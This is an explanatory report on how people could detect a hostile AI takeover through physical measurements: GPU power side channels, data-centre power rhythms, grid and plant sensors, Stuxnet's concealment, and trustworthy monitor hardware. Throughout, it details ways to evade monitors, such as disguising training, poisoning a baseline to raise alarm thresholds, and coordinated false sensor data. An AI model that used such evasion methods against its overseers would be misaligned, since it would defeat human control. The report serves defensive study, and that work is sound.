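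False alarms may come in clusters, which would make waiting for several alarms less useful. If false alarms were independent, two alarms in a row on the original frequencies would have a likelihood ratio of about 7,400. But in one set of recordings, the radio measurements contained about 18 times as much information about the recording session as about the job, because recordings from one session share the same temperature and background radio noise. A warm afternoon could therefore cause several false alarms in a row.

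### A clamp on one chip

A power probe can also help distinguish *training*, which adjusts the numbers inside an AI model, from *inference*, which runs a finished model. This would matter to the custodians if a hostile AI were using captured chips to train a more capable successor.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). Unlike the chip's own power sensor, the probe does not depend on software that a dishonest operator controls.

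They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 freely available language models doing inference and three kinds of training, and of 25 non-AI workloads, including idling. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because the current dips briefly at the end of each round, when the computer updates the model's numbers and spends most of its time moving data to and from memory.

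Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from examples of the other three. These classifiers detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the hardest one.

The researchers recovered most of the loss by adding a rule that changed a recording's label from inference to training if the recording contained the brief dip of an update. This raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. Training has to include updates, so the dip is harder to avoid than a general resemblance to training. However, the researchers designed the rule after seeing which disguise worked best, and a capable AI that knew the rule could look for a way to hide the dip.

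Distinguishing training from inference would not expose a hostile AI that only ran more copies of itself. Running copies is inference, so on a chip that serves language models all day, the current might look normal.

### Learning only what is permitted

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier needs examples of the activity it is meant to catch, and the custodians have no recordings of a hostile AI at work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that needs no such examples. The operator declares what the chip will do, and an inspector records the current as a baseline while the chip does it. The monitor then flags anything that looks different.

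Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was idling and running a small language model, which loads the chip differently when reading prompts than when generating answers. Kimpson used one part of the baseline, the *learning set*, to train a standard anomaly detector to score each five-second stretch of current by how unusual it was for declared work. Kimpson used the other part, the *threshold set*, to set the score above which the monitor flagged a stretch as suspicious, choosing the score that 5% of that set exceeded. Stretches began one second apart, and an alarm started when the monitor had flagged three of five consecutive stretches.

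On the test day, 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, interrupted the declared inference. Kimpson excluded four others that the recordings had cut short. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In separate recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the training stretches for each of five kinds of disguise, although it had never learned from any examples of training.

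The chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours. The monitor was tested for only about 28 minutes while the chip was generating answers with no hidden training running. It raised no alarms in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

A monitor that learns only normal behaviour needs that behaviour to vary little. Detectors of this kind did little better than chance on Gan and colleagues' laptop because ordinary jobs varied so much. Kimpson's chip, by contrast, had only three permitted tasks. An alarm from such a monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared but harmless non-AI programs.

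### Loud and silent failures

The monitor is only as good as its baseline, so Kimpson damaged the baseline in several ways to see what would happen.

In one version, both sets contained only recordings of the chip generating answers, as if the inspector had forgotten to record it while idle. The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This is a *loud failure*, meaning that the monitor is useless but also obviously broken.

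Kimpson then put idle time back into the threshold set but not the learning set. Because the detector had not learned from any idle recordings, it gave them very high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training now scored below the threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work. An honest inspector could cause this *silent failure* by a simple oversight.

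A dishonest operator could deliberately raise the alarm threshold by training while the inspector records the baseline. The set used to choose the threshold held 340 five-second stretches, or about 28 minutes of current measurements. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training, a total of 90 seconds, which made up just over 5% of the enlarged set (18 of 358). Since the threshold is the score that 5% of the set exceeds, it rose into the range of training scores. Kimpson tested the effect on a recording in which training ran alongside permitted inference on the same chip. The monitor had flagged all of this training before the change and flagged none of it afterward. It also raised fewer alarms on declared work, so it would have looked better than before.

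The amount of training needed depends on the false-alarm rate the inspector chooses. At 1% instead of 5%, four stretches (20 seconds of training) were enough, while at 10% it took 38 stretches. Setting the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore makes the baseline easier to corrupt.

When the learning set included training, the monitor learned to classify training as declared work. With training at 7% of the set, it no longer flagged any of another run of the most common kind of training. It completely missed the training that shared the chip with inference only when training made up about 60% of the set.

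If an intruder was already on the machine when somebody recorded its baseline power draw or radio emissions, later readings could match that baseline even though the machine is compromised. The match would show only that the machine is behaving as it did when the baseline was recorded.

### Testing a quiet monitor

As a positive control, Kimpson tested the monitors on undisguised training. The working monitor flagged 100% of it. The monitor whose learning set lacked idle time flagged 0.17%, so a single test would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

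The same test would not have exposed the monitor whose threshold set contained 18 stretches of training. That monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of ordinary training, but it missed all of the training that shared the chip with inference. Ordinary training looks very different from declared work, so most of it scored above the raised threshold. The disguised training looked more like declared work and scored just below the threshold.

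The custodians can calculate how much a passed test should change their confidence in the monitor. Suppose they think the monitor is 80% likely to be sound, 10% likely to have the first fault and 10% likely to have the second, and it passes a test by flagging one stretch of ordinary training. The probability of the first fault drops from 10% to about 0.02%. The probability of the second rises from 10% to about 11%, because the test has nearly ruled out the first fault and a monitor with the second fault passes almost as often as a sound one.

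A positive control therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden activity might. The custodians would have to guess how well an intruder could disguise its activity, and a capable AI may do better than any example they can make. They should vary the tests and keep them secret, because an operator who knows which training the inspector will use could corrupt the baseline enough to hide other activity while leaving that training detectable.

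Better still, the custodians could start with a sound baseline. Kimpson recommends that the inspector witness the recording under conditions in which the operator cannot train models. The custodians could disconnect the machine, start it from the archive's known-good software and record it doing its usual work, but any tampering with the firmware would remain. They would need to record more than one session. In an exploratory check, a short baseline from a single recording flagged 11% of the rest of that recording and 29% of the same declared work on other days.

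Using a detector developed elsewhere is also risky. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published recordings and applied them to the new ones. The detector that had learned from examples of disguised training labelled every stretch of permitted prompt-reading as training. The other missed the hardest of the three recordings in which training and inference shared the chip. Differences between the two teams' measuring equipment may explain some of these errors, but the custodians' equipment would probably also differ from that used to develop the detector.

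### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even if the method worked equally well on every chip, 1,000 monitors that each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours would together produce about 114 an hour.

Measuring the power draw of a whole building avoids the need for a probe on every chip. When many chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between computing and pausing to exchange results, so the building's total power should rise and fall in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated data, using five minutes of readings at a time and with a 1% false-alarm rate, the program detected at least 96% of training that the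 operator did not try to hide.

A fairly simple meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because the readings were too far apart to capture a cycle that lasts about a second.

Testing every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a day's results into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. It caught 87% of training runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In a small experiment on a real chip, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

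Other work with a steady cycle could set off the same alarm. An operator could put batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the cycle, or might install them anyway to protect the grid. The researchers suggest moving the meter between the chips and the batteries. They have not tried the method on a real data centre. Published measurements support their model of training power, but they designed the model of permitted inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

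Measurements from outside the building reveal less. Engineers have traced an oscillation of 14.7 cycles a second on a transmission grid to a single data centre, according to *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026), so a data centre's activity can sometimes be detected from the grid. But a sudden drop in demand can be ambiguous. In a simple model in *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026), the voltage and current at the grid connection are identical whether the computers have stopped working or the building has switched to backup power.

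Most computers draw too little power to stand out on a national scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that a site with 10,000 advanced AI chips draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that, but an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw at least as much, so power draw alone does not identify an AI site. A site with 100 such chips draws about 100 kilowatts and has no distinctive power signature from outside. A hostile AI spread thinly across many ordinary machines would be even harder to find by its power draw, and the custodians would have no clean baseline for most of those machines.

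## How can physical measurements expose false readings from power grids and industrial plants?

A hostile AI that only runs on ordinary computers may be hard to detect from its power draw, but one that interferes with pumps, valves or generators has physical effects outside its computers. In the scenario that Smith and colleagues used, the AI controls water and power supplies. Such an AI can falsify what a control room displays, but people can still measure the actual flow of water with instruments that are not on any network.

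### Two attacks on the same centrifuges

The best-known case is Stuxnet's sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s. The plant's centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Stuxnet contained two separate attacks on the centrifuges, each concealed in a different way.

The older attack, from about 2007, raised the gas pressure. Its code sat inside an industrial controller, between the sensors and the plant's own control program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before striking, then replayed them in a loop to the control program and the control-room screens. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* counts 330 closed valves on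 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a group. Separate pressure controllers should then have opened relief valves. Langner thinks Stuxnet changed their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal.

The newer attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors without replaying recordings. It suspended the control program on a smaller type of controller and raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it sent commands to slow the rotors almost to a standstill, in an attack that lasted 50 minutes. Because the suspended program had stopped updating the controller's memory, any display that read from that memory would have kept showing the last normal speed. The rotors normally spin at a constant speed, so a frozen number would have looked right. Langner calls the belief that this attack also replayed recordings the most common technical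 misconception about Stuxnet.

Langner adds that experienced staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) point out that heavy rotors slow down gradually and might have lost fewer than 200 of their 1,064 revolutions per second before the attack ended. But if the hum followed the rotors' speed, a loss of 200 would still have lowered its pitch by more than three semitones.

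International inspectors had installed cameras at the plant's doors, which recorded workers carrying out 900 to 1,000 centrifuges over about six months, according to Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*. Inspectors later examined the machines in person. Albright and colleagues report that up to 10% of these unreliable centrifuges could fail in a normal year. With 8,692 installed, that would be up to about 435 failures in six months, so the plant was losing more than twice as many as usual.

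The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a bad batch of parts could have caused it. The inspectors could not tell why the machines had failed, and Iran told them it was refurbishing idle equipment. Langner notes that the breakages might have been unrelated to Stuxnet. The plant's output would have been an even worse guide than the crates, because production of enriched uranium rose over the same winter.

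### Readings that have to add up

Power companies already compare their meters with one another, using a method called *state estimation*. It starts from a simple model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, and x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid. H is a table of numbers used to calculate what each meter should read in a given state, and e is the measurement error. There are more meters than unknowns, so in practice no state fits every reading exactly. The computer finds the state x̂ that fits best and calculates the *residual*, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected in that state. If the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably wrong.

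The same method works for water. Take a main that carries 100 litres a second and splits into branch A, with 60, and branch B, with 40. There is one meter on the main and one on each branch. The two branch flows are the unknowns, and the main must carry their sum:

- main = A + B
- meter A = A
- meter B = B

If an intruder makes meter A show 40, the branches add up to 80 while the main shows 100. The best fit adjusts each of the three meters by a third of this gap, about 6.7, so the residual is 20/√3, or about 11.5. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of one litre a second, a threshold of 3 causes false alarms in about 0.3% of checks, and 11.5 is far above it. But the test cannot identify the wrong meter, since all three are equally far from the best fit.

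Engineers designed this test mainly to catch broken meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an intruder can get around it. The intruder chooses a false change c in the estimated state, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves by exactly c, and the residual stays the same:

‖(z + a) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

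In the water example, the intruder could subtract 20 from the readings for both the main and branch A, and the false readings would still add up.

| Situation | Main | Branch A | Branch B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| One false meter | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Two coordinated false meters | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Two false meters that avoid A | 130 | 60 | 70 | 0 |

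An intruder who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always carry out such an attack. On a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, that is about 824 meters. But if the intruder could choose which meters to control, 10 were enough to give one chosen quantity a specific false value in most of Liu and colleagues' simulations on that grid.

The attacker has to know H, which power companies try to keep secret. Liu and colleagues note that an intruder in the control centre could copy it, and later researchers found ways to estimate what an attacker needs from the meter readings alone. The simulations used a simplified, linear model of the grid, so the attack would be less exact on a real one, but an AI that can build a better model could reduce the error.

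### A gauge that somebody reads by hand

Bobba and colleagues, in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, proved that protecting a basic set of measurements is both necessary and sufficient to detect the attack. A basic set contains just enough measurements to calculate the whole state. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result, because an intruder that controls m − n + 1 meters leaves only n − 1 uncompromised, one too few for a basic set.

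Suppose branch A also has a mechanical gauge, and a technician reads 60 on it while the control room shows 40. The mismatch exposes an attack that the residual test missed. But an intruder that knows about the gauge can leave A alone and falsify the main and branch B, as in the last row of the table. A second mechanical gauge, on either the main or branch B, would expose this attack too. There are two unknowns, so two protected readings make a basic set.

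A basic set for the 300-junction grid has about 299 measurements, too many for a few people to read by hand quickly. Bobba and colleagues also considered measuring some of the grid's state variables independently, which can reduce the number of meters that need protection. Checking only some of the meters is still worthwhile. If an attack falsifies 10 of the 1,122 meters, technicians who check 50 at random have about a 37% chance of visiting at least one falsified meter, and checking 200 raises the chance to about 86%. They would have to record the time of each reading because flows on a grid change from minute to minute.

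A lone gauge that contradicts a consistent set of digital readings may simply be broken. Say that the custodians put the chance that somebody is falsifying these flows at 0.1%, and that 2% of mechanical gauges are faulty. The reading of 60 on branch A has a likelihood ratio of about 50 and raises the probability of falsification only to about 5%. If the technician then reads 100 on a gauge on the main, where the screen shows 80, the case is much stronger. The second gauge would have to be faulty as well, and wrong by the same 20 litres. If one faulty gauge in 20 would match by chance, the second reading has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, and the probability rises to about 98%. (A technician who had set both gauges against the same faulty reference would spoil this reasoning.)

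### How many false sensors are too many?

Detecting that some readings are false is easier than working out the true ones. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) studied linear systems with negligible measurement noise, where an intruder can make the sensors it controls show anything. They found that the true state can be recovered despite any q false sensors if and only if every two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

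For example, suppose four gauges measure the level of one water tank, and an intruder can falsify two of them. If two show three metres and two show five, either pair could be false, and no calculation can determine which. The same problem arises whenever an intruder can falsify q sensors and two possible states of the system differ on only 2q. The intruder can make q of those sensors match the wrong state, and the readings are then the same as if that state were true and the other q were false.

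The number of tolerable false sensors is therefore always less than half. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives this simpler limit, but some systems tolerate fewer. In the water example, moving some flow from branch A to branch B changes only two of the three readings. Reliably correcting even one false meter would require any such shift to change more than two. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems can reach the highest possible number, such as four false sensors out of nine or ten, if the operators watch them change for long enough. Steady flow in a pipe is an exception because watching it for longer adds no new information.

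Recovery methods also need a limit on how many sensors the intruder controls. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still assumes a known maximum, but the custodians don't know this number. Fawzi and colleagues treat an attack on the link from a sensor as equivalent to an attack on the sensor itself. If a hundred working sensors send their readings through one server, an intruder who controls that server can falsify all hundred readings. A majority vote among them is then worthless, but one or two gauges that the intruder cannot reach still provide information.

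### Adding a secret disturbance

Stuxnet's older attack replayed recorded readings from a healthy plant, which would have passed many consistency checks because they obeyed the laws of physics. *Physical watermarking* is a defence against such replays. The controller adds small random changes to its commands, keeps them secret, and checks that the readings respond to them. A recording won't show responses to the current changes.

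Suppose readings normally differ from the controller's predictions by random noise with a variance of 1, and the secret changes move the readings by random amounts that also have a variance of 1. During a replay, the prediction includes the effect of the current change, but the reading includes the effect of an old one. Each effect adds 1 to the variance of the differences, raising it from 1 to 3. A test that sums the squares of 20 differences and has a 1% false-alarm rate would catch the replay about 90% of the time.

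*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) points out that the added disturbance, or watermark, inevitably makes the control system perform worse, so engineers want to keep it small. But if its effect on the readings is only a tenth as large as the noise, the same test needs about 66,000 readings, or 18 hours at one per second. Comparing the readings directly with the known changes is more sensitive and would need only about 1,300 readings, or 22 minutes.

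*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns to keep the watermark faint in normal operation and strengthen it when the readings look suspicious. In tests on a software copy of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a physical motor, it detected replays faster than the fixed watermarks in the comparison and disturbed the machine less. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the idea to machines that steer by camera, where an intruder might replay old video.

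Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) proved in *Dynamic Watermarking* that, under certain conditions, the method works even if every sensor is compromised and their false readings are coordinated. Any distortion that escapes detection must have an average power of zero, meaning that it becomes negligible over time. The proof requires that the *actuators*, the devices that carry out commands, do so correctly, that the network is secure, and that the operators have a good model of the plant. An intruder inside the controller, as Stuxnet was, would see the secret changes and could work out the readings that should follow.

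The custodians could ask a plant to do something similar by hand. Every few minutes, a technician beside the pipe would toss a coin and open a small bypass valve if it came up heads. A colleague in the control room, who did not know the results, would write down whether the displayed flow changed. A replay of old readings would match 20 tosses about once in a million attempts. However, an intruder that could read the true sensors might subtract the same amount from every reading, and the display would still respond to the valve, so the technician should also read a mechanical gauge.

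### Clipboards and hand-operated switches

A common mechanical pressure gauge contains a curved metal tube that straightens slightly as the pressure rises, moving a needle. It has no software and needs no power. Many plants still send workers on regular rounds to read these gauges, listen to the machinery and feel for unusual heat or vibration. The rounds are mainly for catching leaks and wear, but a worker who writes the readings on paper also creates a record that an intruder on the network cannot edit. If the worker enters the readings on a networked tablet instead, an intruder could edit them.

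Some displays on the plant floor are digital and take their figures from the same sensor or controller as the control room, so they don't provide an independent check. A display fed by one of the pressure controllers at Natanz could have shown normal pressure throughout the attack if Stuxnet changed the calibration, as Langner believes. Before relying on a gauge, the custodians would need somebody to trace what it is connected to.

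The choice of which physical quantity to measure also matters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control room light showed only that a relief valve had received the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the light as proof that the valve was closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. A thermometer on the pipe beyond the valve gave high readings, but the operators discounted them because the valve had been leaking before the accident and they were used to seeing high temperatures there.

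Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy has been that a nuclear plant with computerised safety systems should also have displays and manual controls that are independent of those computers and of a different design. These must let operators in the main control room monitor critical safety functions and start them by hand. The commission was worried about a software error that could disable every copy of a safety system at once. In 2023 it gave plants more room to justify other arrangements. The backup can also be digital, but a second computer system from another manufacturer gives less protection against an AI that can break into both systems than against a shared bug.

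In December 2015, Russian hackers took control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off substations, leaving about 225,000 customers without power. They also disabled equipment that let the control rooms communicate with the substations. The companies restored power within about six hours by sending crews to close the switches by hand. The crews could see which switches were open without relying on the control-room screens. The hackers had also flooded a company's call centre with calls, which made it harder for customers to report outages. An AI that controlled the telephone network could block such reports far more thoroughly, so the custodians should be prepared to inspect sites in person.

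### A reading from any wall socket

Anyone who can plug in a meter can get some information about a power grid. The large generators on a grid turn in step and produce current that alternates 50 or 60 times a second. When people use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls at every socket on the grid. Faking this reading everywhere would take power on the scale of a power station's output.

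The University of Tennessee runs a monitoring network, FNET/GridEye, with sensors plugged into ordinary sockets. A sudden loss of generation sends a wave across the grid that reaches the sensors at slightly different times, so researchers can estimate where the loss occurred. The sensors rely on satellite clocks and the internet, and a hostile AI might interfere with either. A single battery-backed frequency meter with its own display needs neither, but it cannot locate the source.

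In a large grid whose frequency falls by 0.1 hertz for every 2,500 megawatts of generation it loses, the failure of a 1,000-megawatt power station lowers the frequency by 0.04 hertz, which an inexpensive meter can detect. If the grid operator's website shows no trouble then, the custodians have a reason to ask more questions. But a sudden rise in demand would lower the frequency in much the same way, and losing a 10-megawatt substation would change it by only 0.0004 hertz, far less than it varies in normal operation.

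Small differences can add up over time. In early 2018, a dispute between Serbia and Kosovo left much of Europe's grid slightly short of power for weeks. The frequency averaged about 49.996 Hz instead of 50 Hz, and clocks that use the mains frequency to keep time fell almost six minutes behind. Anyone could have noticed by comparing an oven clock of this kind with a wristwatch.

### An intruder that leaves the machinery alone

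These checks all compare a display with the physical world, so they can't detect a compromise while the display is correct. Between attacks, Stuxnet's older version kept full control of the controller but passed the true readings to the control program and the program's commands to the valves. A technician who compared a mechanical gauge with the screen then would have found they agreed. Similarly, the hackers in Ukraine had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months before they operated any switches.

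An attack may disturb equipment only briefly. Stuxnet's newer version disturbed the rotors for only 65 minutes in about 54 days, in one attack of 15 minutes and another of 50. An inspector who measured rotor speed once, at a random moment, would have had less than a one-in-1,000 chance of catching either attack. Hourly measurements would have had a one-in-four chance of catching the shorter attack and a five-in-six chance of catching the longer one. Regular measurements are therefore much better than a single one, at least against an intruder that does not know when they will be taken.

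An intruder can also keep the damage within the range that people expect. Langner thinks that Stuxnet's creators deliberately avoided breaking hundreds of centrifuges at once, and instead wanted the rotors to wear out early in a plant where breakages were already common. An AI that only copies data or runs more copies of itself can do so without disturbing any industrial process.

Suppose the custodians send people to 20 power stations and waterworks, and every gauge matches its screen. If they think there is only a 10% chance that a hidden takeover would have disturbed at least one of those sites by now, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and a 1% probability of a takeover falls to 0.9%.

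## How can anyone know that the monitors are clean?

Before the custodians clamp a probe around a server's power cable, computers have helped to design its circuits, make its chips, calibrate it and choose its delivery route. If a hostile AI was already in any of those computers, it could have altered the probe before anybody unpacked it. The custodians could test the probe with a second instrument, but the AI could have altered that in the same way. The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, points out that tools for checking hardware automatically only move the problem, because somebody then has to check the tools.

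Nothing ends this regress with certainty. In practice, people stop when they reach something the intruder had no plausible way to influence. This is easier than it sounds, because tampering with a monitor in advance requires foresight as well as access. Thompson's compiler attack worked because he knew the compiler would be used to compile the login program. Someone who tampered two years ago with a probe that measures electric current would have had to predict which signals it should hide today. But if the probe accepts software updates or contains a radio, the intruder can send it instructions later, so the custodians should prefer monitors with neither feature.

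### Parts that a person can inspect

Huang's main answer is simplicity. With two colleagues, he designed Betrusted, a handheld device that can do little besides private messaging. Its keyboard contains only switches and wires, and the owner can check it by holding it up to a light. The transistors on its black-and-white display are large enough to inspect with a cheap microscope, and Huang thinks there are too few of them to implement an attack. A typical colour display depends on a controller chip with millions of transistors.

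The processor is harder to check. Huang planned to use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner configures after buying it. The owner can place the circuits at random, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which few parts to alter. Sabotage that worked for every placement would need so much extra circuitry that an X-ray should show a larger chip.

Nuclear inspectors have similar rules for their instruments. Geelhood (2001) calls for simple hardware with no unnecessary functions, a minimal operating system or none, and copies of the compilers that produced the software.

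Simple devices can make only simple measurements. A float in a water tank leaves no room for a backdoor, but it cannot read network traffic. An optical splitter is almost as simple, but Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* notes that turning the light it diverts into data takes a complex signal processor. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an extreme option for governments that cannot trust any monitor of one another's AI chips. They could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. That needs very little equipment, but the chips then do no useful work.

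### Equipment older than the intruder

The age of hardware can also be a reason to trust it. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) is about instruments that confirm a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Such an instrument measures the warhead's radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail". The warhead's owner worries that the instrument will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that a hidden switch will make it show "pass". After thirty years of research, nobody had built one that both sides would accept.

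Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit from photographs. Probably nobody sabotaged it to defeat an inspection system that had not yet been imagined. The computer is also so limited that hidden software would have little room to work. The whole measuring program is about 4,000 bytes. In tests with laboratory sources in place of a warhead, the computer clearly distinguished 150 measurements of a reference source from 150 in which the researchers had added a second, weak source.

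The argument from age is even stronger when the suspect is an AI. A system that first ran in 2026 cannot have altered a meter that left the factory in 1985 and has stayed in a sealed box since. But the custodians need evidence of the meter's age, evidence that the box stayed sealed, and a rough date for when the intruder first existed. Factories still make the 6502 processor, so a chip stamped with an old date could be new. Kütt and Glaser propose confirming the age of the parts, or using X-ray microscopy to compare them with the known circuit. Their prototype also needed two new circuit cards to connect the radiation detector, and the argument from age doesn't apply to those cards.

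Old equipment is hard to maintain. If 5% of a sealed stock fails each year, only about 60% will still work after ten years, and the custodians can't replace the failures with new units without losing the protection of age. Instruments also drift, and adjusting an old gauge against a modern reference makes it depend on that reference's history. Some instruments can be checked against simple physical references instead. Melting ice is at 0°C, so a bucket of it is enough to check a thermometer. A column of fresh water ten metres high adds about 0.98 bar of pressure, so a long hose is enough to check a pressure gauge. A probe that records rapid changes in a chip's current has no such simple reference.

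### Different suppliers

Buying monitors from several suppliers protects against one dishonest company, especially if the suppliers are in rival countries whose spies are unlikely to cooperate. It protects less well against a single AI that has broken into factories in both countries. Different brands may also contain the same chip, or chips from the same factory, since most chip designers now outsource manufacturing. The custodians would have to trace each monitor's parts as well as check its brand.

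Buying unpredictably may help more. If a custodian picks a shop by rolling dice and buys a multimeter off the shelf, an intruder could be sure of having tampered with that multimeter only by altering the whole product line. That would leave thousands of altered multimeters for other people to examine.

### Choosing which copies to dismantle

Arms-control researchers have turned this idea into a procedure. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes it for cases where inspectors must use a measuring device in the other side's facility and cannot examine it afterwards, because it may hold secrets. The other side, called the host, presents several identical copies of the device. The inspectors randomly pick one to use and one or more others to take home and dismantle. The host doesn't know in advance which copy the inspectors will use, so it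 cannot target only that one for tampering.

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) also recommends that the two sides design the device together, jointly test the chosen copy before using it, and keep the remaining copies under joint seal as spares. For the custodians, the supplier plays the role of the host.

Suppose there are ten copies and an intruder has tampered with one. If the custodians dismantle k copies chosen at random, and dismantling always reveals tampering, the chance of catching it is:

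1 − C(9, k) / C(10, k) = k/10

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Dismantling three copies gives a 30% chance, and a 90% chance requires dismantling nine.

That sounds discouraging, but the intruder gains nothing unless the tampered copy is the one in use. The chance of that is only one in ten, however many others the custodians dismantle. The intruder could tamper with more copies, say t of them, but this also makes discovery more likely. Its chance of getting a tampered copy into use undetected is:

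(t/10) × C(10 − t, k) / C(9, k)

The first factor is the chance that the copy in use has been tampered with, and the second is the chance that all k dismantled copies are clean. The table shows the intruder's best choice of t in each case.

| Copies dismantled | Chance of catching one tampered copy | Intruder's best number to tamper with | Chance that this succeeds | Chance that this is caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
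| 1 | 10% | 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 3 | 17.5% | 53% |
| 3 | 30% | 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 10% | 90% |

Dismantling more than five copies makes discovery more likely but does not reduce the intruder's chance of success below 10%. Starting with more copies lowers that limit. If the custodians start with 100 copies and dismantle 50, the intruder's best chance is 1%.

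Random selection works against tampering that affects only some of the copies. If a hostile AI corrupted the design, all ten are bad, and the result depends entirely on whether the people who dismantle them can recognise what is wrong. MacArthur and colleagues warn that the method changes the problem without solving it. Somebody still has to examine the copies, and guards or seals have to keep them from being altered after selection. The 2012 paper states that the practicalities are not well understood. It also assumes that both sides want the agreement to succeed, which a hostile AI would not. The custodians should at least select the copies with dice, since an intruder might control a computer's random numbers.

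### Looking for changes inside a chip

A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. In 2023, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested how well examiners could find such changes on four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, from oldest to newest). The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them changed the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places, and the examiners did not know where.

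They removed silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer of circuits was visible, then photographed that layer with an electron microscope, which took between 23 and 53 hours per chip. Software then compared the photographs with the design file, one *cell* at a time. A cell is a small block of transistors that performs a single logical operation.

They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the newest of the four chips, a 28-nanometre design, where one kind of cell had replaced another. The software also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, 360 of them on the newest chip. Dust or debris caused many of the false alarms. A person could look through 517 photographs in a day or two, so the method is practical for a few chips. But it destroys the chips it checks, so it has to be used on a random sample. The processors in today's AI servers are also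 several generations newer than any of the four tested.

The changes in this test were at random positions, but a real attacker would choose more carefully. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same photographs. In all four generations they found pairs of cells that look the same or nearly the same but do different things. Most were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. By swapping such cells, they designed a backdoor for a small processor called Ibex that gives an attacker's program privileges it should not have. Their improved comparison method caught every change in the original test, but it cannot detect a swap between two cells that look identical.

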